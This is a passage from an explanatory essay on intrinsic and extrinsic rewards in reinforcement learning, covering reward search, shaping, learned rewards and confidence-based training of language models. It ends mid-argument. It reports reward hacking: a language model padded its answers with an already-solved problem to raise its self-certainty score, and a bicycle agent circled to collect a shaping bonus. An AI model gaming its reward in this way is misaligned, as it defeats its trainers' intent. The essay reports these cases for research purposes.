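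Part of the gain over the simplest rewards comes from penalizing hunger, not from play. Suppose the agent gets a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else. Its estimates for every action start close to zero and barely change until it happens to eat. Now suppose each hungry step gives −0.01. With γ at 0.99, an endless run of such steps is worth −0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or −1, so the starting estimates are far too optimistic. Whenever the agent tries an action, its estimate for that action falls, so actions it hasn't tried look better and it explores them. Singh and colleagues think this is why the best function beat the best of the zero-when-hungry functions by such a large margin. The best fitness-based function also gives a negative reward for hunger, so it is a fairer baseline for testing the reward for opening boxes.

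The researchers also made the search easier by deciding that rewards could depend on whether a box was half open, so the search only had to find how much reward to give for that.

### A bird that forgets where it has looked

The 2010 paper added an experiment in which the useful reward depended on the agent's own history. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, and there is always one worm at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

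The bird builds a model of its world and plans with it as far ahead as it likes, but the model uses only what the bird currently observes and keeps no record of which corridors it has just checked. The model therefore predicts worms where the bird has found them before, even just after it has eaten there, and a bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck.

Singh and colleagues gave the search two ingredients, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently:

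$$r = \beta_F\,\varphi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The term φ_F is 1 just after the bird eats and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. If the bird repeats an action after one step, the second term of the reward is 0. After two steps it is half of β_c, and after a hundred steps it is 99% of β_c.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
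|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward function weighted variety nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and the bird ate about 376 times as many worms as one rewarded for eating alone. Without any reward for eating, it would have eaten worms only by accident. The reward for variety suits a world where the worms keep moving because, unlike a bonus based on total visits, it never runs out. An old action becomes rewarding again if the bird hasn't taken it for long enough.

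### Why a proxy can beat the real objective

The bird rewarded only for worms did badly because of its poor memory. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that such limits are the general reason for giving an agent goals that differ from its designer's. An agent may have too little time to learn, too little memory, or too little computing power to plan far ahead. A suitable reward can partly make up for these limits.

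They tested this by varying how far ahead a bird could plan. This bird could see the worm, which might be up to eight steps away. With no planning, it acted randomly under any reward. If it could plan eight steps or more, a reward for worms alone gave the best possible behaviour. In between, the bonus for variety helped a great deal, because a bird too far from the worm to plan a route to it still searched systematically. In some cases the bonus was worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

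The best reward also depends on how the agent is limited. In another grid world, the middle of the grid was a dark room two squares long, and the agent couldn't tell the two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The search found a reward that penalised the agent for going where its model was systematically wrong and gave it a small bonus for things it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, compared with 0.014 for the agent rewarded only for worms.

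That penalty is almost the opposite of Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward, which agents received for prediction errors. An agent should go where its predictions fail if it can improve its model there, but should keep away if its model can never represent the place correctly, as with the dark room. So a search of this kind doesn't always favour curiosity.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. Samuelson and Swinkels argue similarly that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about her expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, she does better if she also values things like eating and sex, because she can't work out how a meal, for example, will affect how many descendants she has.

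### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Engineers often add a bonus just to help an agent find the policy that is already best under the original reward. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in a set of course slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that was rewarded for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so each lap added to its total reward.

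Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives each state *s* a number φ(*s*), its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

Take γ as 1 for simplicity, and let a square near the goal have potential 2 and one further away have potential 1. Moving closer earns 1 and moving back costs 1, so a lap earns nothing. Over any longer route, the potentials of all the squares in between cancel:

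$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses along a route are added up, only the potentials of its first and last states remain. If every route ends at a state with potential zero, the bonuses change the value of all routes from the same start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this in every environment. The practical advantage may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that on a humanoid robot these bonuses sped up learning only slightly compared with ordinary shaping, but their size mattered much less.

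Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards have to do something that shaping can't. Shaping adds a potential-based bonus, which is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates that it gradually corrects as it learns. The effect of a bonus for opening boxes might therefore wear off before the boxes contained any food. Shaping fails for a more basic reason with the forgetful bird, because it doesn't change which policy looks best to the bird under the worm reward, and that policy is the one that gets it stuck.

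A later theory brings the two approaches closer by extending the idea of a state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, include everything the agent has observed so far in its state. The value of being at *s* with history *h* is then the sum of two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

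Here *h*₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what being at *s* would be worth to an ideal learner that still knew only *h*₀. The value of information is how much better that learner could do with what it has learned since.

They illustrate the idea with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. Going to look uses energy, but if the bush is better, the caterpillar can stay and benefit for the rest of its life. If not, it goes back to the weed and never needs to check again. A caterpillar that cares enough about the future should therefore look.

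An ideal learner would take the value of information into account from the start and wouldn't need a bonus. Ordinary learning programs don't, and on this theory, novelty bonuses make up for that. The theory also explains why the noisy television is a trap. The agent gets a lot of information about the static, but that information has no value because none of it helps the agent get more reward later.

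Lidayan, Dennis and Russell then apply Ng and colleagues' formula to histories instead of physical states. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls as the agent learns, the bonus eventually becomes too small to make a bad policy look good. They tested this with the *Mountain Car* problem, in which a weak car has to back up one side of a valley to gather enough speed to climb the other. A reward for being far from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the bonus. Using distance as an ordinary potential preserved the right policy but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. When the potential was roughly the furthest distance the car had reached so far in training, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

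They propose a similar fix for curiosity. Part of the potential would be the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples. The agent would then earn that part of its bonus only when the model's accuracy exceeded its previous best, which is close to a reward for learning progress.

This guarantee holds only if the bonus fades to zero, so it doesn't suit the bird, which needs to keep searching for as long as worms keep moving. The best kind of bonus therefore depends on whether the agent can eventually learn everything it needs or has a limit that experience can't remove.

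### From exhaustive search to learned rewards

Trying 54,000 functions one by one is practical only for tiny worlds. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies small programs and keeps the most successful. In the food-and-water world, this method found a better reward function than the exhaustive search did, using the same information about hunger and thirst, because it wasn't restricted to a short list of values. Adding up to four irrelevant variables hardly slowed it down.

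Other researchers improved the reward function by gradient ascent, making many small changes that each increase the agent's score. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) did this while the agent was acting. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng and coworkers, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn their policies by gradients too. Its method improved the score within single episodes of one task, so it could not reward exploration that would raise the score only in a later episode.

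Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, removed that restriction. Their reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input, and they train it over many lives:

1. A new agent starts with a random policy and a new task.
2. It updates its policy several times, using only the rewards from the network.
3. The program calculates how a small change in the network would have changed those updates, and how that would have affected the task reward over the agent's whole life.
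4. It changes the network in the direction that would have raised this total, and the agent carries on learning.

A life can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in full. So the program traces only a few at a time and uses a second network to estimate the task reward for the rest of the life.

In one test, an agent had to find a goal hidden in a set of empty rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for a life of 200 episodes and moved for the next life. The network learned rewards that sent the agent to places it hadn't tried until it found the goal, and then straight back there in every later episode of that life. This is better evidence than the bird experiment that selection can produce something like curiosity, because Zheng and colleagues didn't give their network a formula for novelty. In the bird experiment, Singh and colleagues wrote the bonus for variety themselves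 and left the search to set its weight.

Zheng and colleagues describe a policy as knowledge of how to act and a reward function as knowledge of what to aim for. Passing on a reward function is slower than passing on a policy, since each new agent has to learn its own policy from the rewards. But the learned rewards still helped when the researchers changed how actions worked or used a different kind of learning agent, while policies passed on directly worked much less well.

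Since 2023, language models have also written reward functions. In Eureka, a system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 writes several candidate functions as code, the system trains simulated robots with each, and GPT-4 revises the code based on the results. Its functions beat human experts' functions on 83% of 29 tasks. This is the same nested search as in the Boxes experiment, with the task score as fitness, except that the language model starts with sensible guesses. Most of its functions are specific to one task, such as spinning a pen, so they don't much resemble curiosity.

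In the same year, Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues built Motif, a closer parallel. They asked a language model which of two messages from the dungeon game *NetHack* described the better event, and turned its answers into a reward. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained directly on the score. Training on a proxy again worked better than training on the objective, but here the useful knowledge came from human writing rather than from selection over many lives.

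### Is the difference only one of directness?

Singh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that no feature strictly separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Evolution builds in a reward, whether for eating or for play, because it led to more offspring on average. Rewarded activities differ in how directly they are connected to reproductive success. Sex is more directly connected than childhood play, but both are only predictors of it. On this view, people call a reward extrinsic when the connection is direct and obvious, and intrinsic when it is indirect and uncertain.

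Barto compares the evolution of intrinsic rewards to secondary reward. A backgammon program learns to value an early move because the move predicts a win much later. Similarly, evolution makes an activity rewarding because the activity predicts reproductive success, but this happens over generations rather than within one life. Evolution can do this only with things that stay the same for many generations. A preference for the kind of place where food tends to grow might evolve, but not a preference for one particular hillside, unless the food stayed there for a very long time.

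Barto offers an evolutionary explanation for why curiosity seems so internal. An animal's surroundings may change from one generation to the next, but its offspring inherit much the same brain. Signals that an event is unexpected, or that the animal hasn't done something lately, are available in every environment, so evolution can attach rewards to them.

The account convincingly explains where such rewards come from, but it has trouble distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic rewards even in its own examples. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness, but both make eating possible. When the boxes always contain food, an agent can eat one step after opening a box, whereas after drinking it still has to walk to another corner of the grid. Opening a box leads more directly to eating, so its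 reward should be the more extrinsic of the two. The labels seem to follow what the behaviour looks like in animals, where drinking is a bodily need and handling objects is play.

Directness also depends on facts that make no difference to the agent. Two agents could have the late-food reward function and live in identical grids, except that the boxes will fill with food at step 10,000 in only one of them. For the first half of their lives, the agents get the same rewards for the same actions and learn the same things. Opening boxes serves fitness in only one grid, but nothing in either agent reflects that. The distant link to food explains why a search would choose this reward function, but both agents are motivated by the difference between −0.01 and −0.05.

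The same gap appears in people, because Ryan and Deci's definition depends on a person's own reasons, which may not match how directly an activity affects reproduction. A couple using contraception may have sex purely because they enjoy it, which makes it intrinsically motivated, although few activities are more directly linked to reproduction. A wish for approval may well be built in too, and it surely affects the number of someone's descendants only indirectly, but working for praise is a standard example of extrinsic motivation. Directness is therefore one possible definition of "intrinsic" among several, and it classifies some familiar cases differently from the psychologists' definition.

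### When the environment changes

A proxy is useful only while it predicts the thing it stands for. In the grid where the boxes never fill, the agent will keep opening them for the rest of its life, because the reward for opening them is primary and doesn't extinguish. The same persistence prepared the other agent for the arrival of food, but here it wastes time. A human taste for sugar has a similar problem. It presumably helped when ripe fruit was the main source of sugar, but it is less helpful now that supermarkets make sugary food easy to get.

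Designers face this problem whenever they test a reward in one setting and use it in another. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that a designer usually chooses a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, and that it may lead to bad behaviour in a new one, such as unfamiliar terrain. They suggest that the agent treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those scenarios, and act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. In their tests this reduced harmful side effects. An individual animal has no comparable remedy, because evolution had no intentions for it to infer.

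A proxy reward can still work after the environment changes. Sorg and colleagues took the reward that worked best in the dark-room world and tried it in one where a giant fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent's model couldn't represent the fan correctly either. With this reward, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for a reward chosen for that world and 0.034 for a reward for worms alone. The proxy still worked because it led the agent to avoid places its model got wrong, and both worlds had such places.

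A proxy can also become outdated because the agent changes. The bonus for variety helped a bird that could plan only a few steps ahead, but once a bird could plan all the way to the worm, no bonus could improve on the reward for eating alone. A large enough bonus would presumably make the bird do worse, by sending it to a neglected corner when it already knew where the worm was.

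## Does "intrinsic" mean more than computed inside the agent?

One possible meaning of "intrinsic" is distance from fitness. In computer science, the word often has a simpler meaning: an intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, while an extrinsic reward comes from outside. For example, a reward based on a program's measure of its own surprise is intrinsic, while points from a video game are extrinsic. Whether this definition works depends on what counts as inside the agent.

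### Where reward signals come from

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and its environment. A "critic" in the environment turns states into reward signals and sends these to the agent. If the agent box represents a whole animal, every reward comes from outside the animal. Barto thinks this is why many people believe that reinforcement learning can represent only extrinsic motivation.

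Barto answers by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is everything beyond the animal's skin or the robot's casing. The internal environment is everything within the body except the component that learns from reward, so it includes blood sugar, hormones, memories and the critic itself. A pat on the head can trigger a reward signal, but the signal arises in the brain, as it does when a thirsty animal drinks or when someone recalls a happy afternoon. All reward signals, including those for food, therefore come from inside the organism but outside the learning component. Barto keeps the critic outside the learner because a learner with full control over its own rewards would have no need to do anything but reward itself.

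Barto also rejects sorting rewards by whether their triggers are internal or external, because curiosity and hunger both involve things inside and outside the agent. Curiosity usually needs an object to be curious about, and the reward for food depends on the state of the body. In 1971, Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they ran more slowly straight away, without first having to learn that the food was now less rewarding.

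The increase in estimated value that acts as a secondary reward arises inside the learner in the strictest sense, but almost nobody calls it intrinsic. An engineer could also easily move the calculation of a novelty bonus to a server in another building, and the agent would receive the same numbers and learn the same behaviour.

Oudeyer and Kaplan also warn against treating "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". They describe three reasons why a child might do homework thoroughly. A child who fears punishment from his parents has an external, extrinsic motivation. A child who believes that homework will help her get her dream job has an internal motivation, but it is still extrinsic, because she is working for something separate from the homework. Only a child who finds maths problems as much fun as a video game is intrinsically motivated.

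Barto would also count the frightened child's reward signals as internal, since the child's brain produces them. Oudeyer and Kaplan use "internal" to describe where the reward comes from, while Barto uses it to describe where the signal arises. Under either meaning, the child with career plans shows that a reward can be internal without being intrinsic.

### Means and ends

Ryan and Deci's own criterion is whether the activity is a means to something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who loves tennis but doesn't much like having to cycle to the court. The cycling is extrinsically motivated, even though the child does it only to play tennis, which is intrinsically motivated.

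They also remark that drawing the line this way "can be circular". Suppose a child plays tennis for pleasure. Playing produces the pleasure, as it might produce a trophy, but one might say that the pleasure isn't a separate outcome because it is inherent in playing. If "inherent" just means the sort of satisfaction people get from doing something for its own sake, the definition explains nothing.

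Self-determination theorists partly answer this by calling a pleasure inherent if the person couldn't have it without the activity. But many pleasures pass that test. Nobody can have the pleasure of eating a peach without eating one, so eating for the taste would be intrinsically motivated, whereas Oudeyer and Kaplan use the search for food as a typical example of a motivation that isn't intrinsic.

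The closest counterpart in reinforcement learning is the distinction between primary and secondary reward, because an agent values a secondary reward only for the primary reward it predicts. But this distinction doesn't separate curiosity from hunger either, since, as Baldassarre points out, extrinsic and intrinsic motivations both generate primary rewards.

### Comparing information regardless of its meaning

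Oudeyer and Kaplan replace the means–end criterion with a definition based on Berlyne's collative variables. They call a motivation intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing information, whatever the information is about. A measure that assumes a sensor reports energy, temperature or colour does not qualify.

Suppose an engineer swaps the wires of a robot's battery gauge and thermometer without changing its program. If the program rewarded a full battery, it would now reward heat, and the robot might stay beside a radiator until its battery ran out. A reward for unfamiliar combinations of readings would still work, because it doesn't depend on which sensor produces which reading.

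This definition avoids the circle because it doesn't mention purposes. It also allows rewards that have little to do with learning. Oudeyer and Kaplan include a class they call morphological, which depends only on how the robot's senses relate to one another at the moment. One example is a reward for sound and picture varying together, which need not fade with experience. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* adopts their definition and describes extrinsic reward, in contrast, as a static function of the environment, but a morphological reward fits both descriptions.

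The definition has to apply to rewards, because the same behaviour can have different motives. Berlyne noted that people also seek information to solve a practical problem, or for the social status that learning brings. Someone watching a student in a library couldn't tell which motive the student had.

### Brain, body and usefulness

Berlyne also drew the contrast by noting that hunger, thirst and similar sources of extrinsic motivation involve organs other than the sense organs and the nervous system. Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, builds on much the same idea, proposing that extrinsic motivations generate learning signals from events in the body's homeostatic regulation, while intrinsic motivations generate them from events within the brain. This distinction concerns what the signal measures rather than where it is computed. The brain produces both hunger and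 surprise, but hunger reflects the state of the body, while surprise reflects the brain's own predictions.

By 2019 Baldassarre had revised the account. Extrinsic motivations can also monitor resources in the world, as when an animal smells prey. The most typical intrinsic motivations, which Baldassarre calls epistemic, need a component that learns, a mechanism that measures that component's knowledge or how fast it is changing, and a component that uses the measurement. For example, the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, may detect that an object is new. The resulting signal may then help the hippocampus remember the object or prompt the motor system to pick it up.

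A count bonus doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it records how often the agent has visited a state rather than how well it has learned it. Empowerment doesn't fit either, because it measures what the agent's actions can do. Baldassarre classes both as "other" intrinsic motivations because they still help an agent gain knowledge and skills, which is the purpose that unites the whole group. Baldassarre says "epistemic motivations" might have been a better name for all of them, because "intrinsic" misleadingly suggests "internal".

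For robots, Baldassarre replaces bodily resources with the user's goals, so whether a reward is intrinsic depends on what the user wants. Suppose a robot earns reward for entering unfamiliar rooms. The reward is intrinsic if the owner wants the robot to know the building before it starts delivering parcels, but extrinsic if the owner wants a map of the building, because entering unfamiliar rooms is then the robot's job.

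The account of Singh, Lewis and Barto has this feature too, since examining the agent alone doesn't show how directly a reward relates to fitness. Barto compares the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward to that between basic and applied research, which is clear enough in general but hard to identify in a particular experiment without knowing its context. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, whose authors include Ryan and Barto, describes intrinsically motivated activities as ones that animals seem to do "for their own sake". It also describes them as a source of skills that later raise fitness, which is compatible with the first description.

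### Rewards that depend on the agent's own policy

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) proposes a formal test in which a reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, and intrinsic if it also depends explicitly on the agent's policy. Where the reward arises does not matter, so sugar in the mouth and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward network are both extrinsic.

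The review's main example is the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent seeks the widest possible variety of future actions and states. The agent chooses its policy, π, to maximise

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(H(A\mid s_t) + w\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is high when the agent's choice of action is unpredictable, and the second is high when the action's result is unpredictable. The weight *w* sets how much the second term counts.

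The first term amounts to a reward of −log₂ π(*a* | *s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. If an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, each action earns 2 bits. If it later chooses one of them 90% of the time, that action earns only 0.15 bits, even though the action and state are the same.

Such an agent can look after itself without any reward for doing so. Suppose its moves always have the intended result, so the second term is zero, and γ is 0.9. Wandering freely forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20 bits. If its battery will run out after five moves, after which it can only stand still, wandering is worth only 8.2 bits. If it walks straight to a charger three steps away, it gets 0 bits on the way, but if the charge then lasts for good, the plan is worth 0.9³ × 20, or 14.6 bits, so the agent goes to the charger.

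The review's other criterion is that an intrinsic objective sits at the top of the agent's hierarchy of aims. This objective is single and permanent, such as variety. Below it are temporary drives such as thirst, and below those are goals such as walking to a particular well. Reinforcement learning researchers usually reverse this order and treat curiosity as a means to more reward. The single objective is meant to end the chain of explaining each goal by a further goal. Barto is sceptical that one principle could account for all intrinsic motivation.

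A reward can meet one criterion but not the other. A robot that earns reward only for a full battery has nothing above that reward in its hierarchy, yet the reward doesn't depend on its policy. If an engineer gives a delivery agent a small bonus for varying its actions, the bonus depends on the policy but isn't the agent's main aim.

The policy test also does not fit some of the review's own examples well. The second entropy term depends on the environment and the action, not on the policy. The review approximates information gain by making *w* large and letting the "state" stand for the agent's beliefs, but the larger *w* is, the less the policy matters. The review also calls empowerment policy-dependent, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's formula takes the maximum over every way the agent could choose its actions, including ways it never uses. Once the agent knows how its world works, a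 square on the open floor has the same empowerment under any policy. An approximation that uses the agent's actual policy does depend on that policy, but it is a different quantity.

The test also depends on what the state includes. Barto notes that a robot's policy, value function and model can all be part of its internal environment. If they are, every reward is a function of state and action, so no reward passes the test. The test makes sense only if "state" leaves out the agent's own policy.

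### Six rewards, seven criteria

The table applies the criteria to six rewards. The battery belongs to a parcel-delivery robot. The learned value is the agent's secondary reward. The salient events are the changes in light and sound that earned the 2004 playroom agent a reward.

| Criterion for "intrinsic" | Thirst | Battery charge | Novelty count | Empowerment, known dynamics | Learned value | Salient events |
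|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arises inside the organism or machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is not a means to another reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compares information regardless of meaning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Concerns knowledge and skill, not resources or the user's goals | No | No | Yes ("other") | Yes ("other") | No | Yes |
| Is far from fitness or the designer's goal | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes |
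| Depends on the agent's policy | No | No | Indirectly | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Is at the top of the agent's aims | No | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | No | Depends on the agent |

The learned value is the oddest case because the 2026 test, taken literally, counts it as intrinsic even though it is the most instrumental reward in the table. It passes the test because a value function is calculated on the assumption that the agent follows its policy, so it depends explicitly on that policy.

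The novelty count depends on the policy only through the agent's history, so two agents with the same policy can have different counts if one has run for longer. The reward for salient events is also a mixed case, because its size comes from comparing a prediction with what happened, which fits Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, but the designers chose to reward only light and sound. To do that, they had to know what the sensor readings represented.

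The battery reward is hard to classify by its distance from fitness. Charging delivers no parcels, so rewarding it is less directly useful than rewarding each delivery, yet the battery reward is the closest thing a robot has to hunger.

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing questions about mechanism with questions about function. Policy dependence and the comparison of information concern how a program computes the reward, while distance from fitness concerns what the reward is good for. There is little reason to expect these criteria to pick out the same rewards, because the same mechanism can have different functions, as with the robot that enters unfamiliar rooms. Different mechanisms can also share a function. For example, novelty counts and prediction errors can both help an agent explore.

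### Language models trained on their own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also called some rewards used to train language models "intrinsic". Researchers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding answers that match known solutions, which someone has to supply. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that instead rewards the model for confidence in what it writes.

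A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\ln\big(|V|\;p_i(j)\big)$$

Here |*o*| is the number of tokens in the answer, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and *p*ᵢ(*j*) is the probability of token *j* at step *i*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score for a step is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.43 if one has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The formula doesn't use the correct answer.

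During training, the model writes seven answers to each problem. The program compares the self-certainty of each answer with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make the more confident answers likelier and the less confident ones less likely. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 mathematics problems and compared their reward with two others, one for correct answers and one for agreeing with the model's own most common answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model:

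| Reward during training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on programming, which none of these runs trained on. This can work because models tend to be more confident when they are right, so rewarding confidence also favours correct answers.

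Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of the reward. In one, the original model scored the answers throughout training. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding an already solved second problem to the end of its answer. Its answers grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. In the other version, the model in training scored its own answers, so the scorer changed along with it, and this didn't happen.

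The second version also has problems. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on self-certainty and two related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below its starting level, although one model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Much of the early improvement seems to have come from following instructions better rather than reasoning better, and models that already followed instructions well gained little. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step.

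In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind they tried. They attribute this to *sharpening*, in which training strengthens the preferences a model already has. This improves accuracy when the model's first choice is usually right, but reinforces its errors when it is confidently wrong. How soon a model collapsed depended mainly on how well its initial confidence matched its accuracy, and much less on the details of the method. That may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' runs looked stable. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, so He and colleagues still see a use for these rewards in adapting a model to a particular task.

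*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73% to zero. In another example, a model listing the divisors of 284 worked out that 284 ÷ 2 is 142 and checked its list repeatedly, but still left out 142. Its self-certainty was higher than at an earlier, more accurate stage of training.

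Lu and colleagues' remedy is to reward an answer only if its confidence holds up throughout:

1. The program ranks the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and averages the certainty in ten windows along the ranking.
2. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows.
3. An answer earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program ignores very short answers, and skips any problem for which all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

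Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75% to 71% with this method and from 69% to 25% with Intuitor. The reward still contains no information about which answers are correct. The tests covered only mathematics and science, on models with up to about three billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works for much larger models.

### Is confidence an intrinsic reward?

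He and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if the model alone generates it, which is the location criterion again. They class a reward for reasoning that helps a model predict the next piece of ordinary text as external, because the answers come from the text. In curiosity research, though, a reward for better predictions is a standard example of an intrinsic reward.

Self-certainty fully meets the policy test when the model scores itself, because the probabilities in the formula are the policy. It fails the test when the original model scores the text, because the reward is then a fixed function of the text. The test therefore separates two rewards with the same formula, and the models trained on them behaved differently.

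Passing the test doesn't make a reward resemble curiosity, though. One reward that Zhang and colleagues tried is the average of log π over an answer's tokens. The maximum occupancy principle rewards each action with −log π. Apart from the averaging, these are the same quantity with opposite signs, so the first pushes an agent towards a single way of acting and the second towards as many ways as possible.

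Self-certainty partly meets Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, since it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. But it compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution rather than comparing stimuli with each other. It is also highest when the model has no uncertainty, whereas Berlyne's variables involve uncertainty that makes a situation interesting. Some other methods that He and colleagues describe are closer to curiosity. In R-Zero, for example, a model earns reward for setting problems on which another model is about 50% confident.

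Self-certainty only partly fits Baldassarre's account of intrinsic motivation. It reflects events inside the model, but intrinsic motivations are supposed to lead to new knowledge and skills, and He and colleagues conclude that sharpening amplifies what the model already prefers. Singh, Lewis and Barto's account fits better, because confidence is a proxy for correctness and is useful as long as the two are correlated.

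### Which differences are real?

Location separates none of these rewards. Two of the other criteria, slightly adjusted, mark differences that affect how an agent behaves.

One criterion is whether the reward for the same event changes as the agent changes. This is broader than dependence on the policy, because it includes novelty counts and prediction errors. Such a reward can fade as the agent learns, and the agent has to maximise a reward that keeps changing. Learned values also change, so the criterion must also require the reward to be primary. The other criterion is whether the reward depends on what the information is about. If it doesn't, an engineer can reuse it unchanged on a robot with different sensors, but it can't favour one subject over another.

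Whether a reward depends on meaning is separate from whether it changes as the agent learns. Empowerment with known dynamics doesn't depend on meaning, but it stays fixed. A reward for getting better at pouring tea changes with the agent's skill, but computing it requires knowing what tea is. Calling a reward "intrinsic" doesn't specify which of these properties it has. Rewards also differ in how far they are from fitness, but that depends on the reward's history and surroundings, not on what the agent computes.

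None of this amounts to intrinsic motivation in Ryan and Deci's sense. The birdwatcher's interest in birds is intrinsic motivation in people, though it doesn't meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. A girl who collects surprising facts to impress her teacher is seeking novelty and surprise, but her motivation is extrinsic. Self-certainty passes the policy test as fully as any reward can, but nothing in it corresponds to enjoying a problem or taking it up willingly. The child who does homework for a future career and the child who does it for fun might read the same pages, make the same mistakes and improve at the same rate, so someone would have to find out why each of them was doing it to tell them apart.

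## Can an agent that maximises a reward do something for its own sake?

A child who does homework for a future career and a child who does it for fun want different things from it. A reinforcement-learning agent seems to want only one thing from anything it does, which is reward. This suggests an argument that no such agent can be intrinsically motivated:

1. A curious agent explores in order to get reward.
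2. The reward is separable from the exploring.
3. So the agent explores for a separable outcome.

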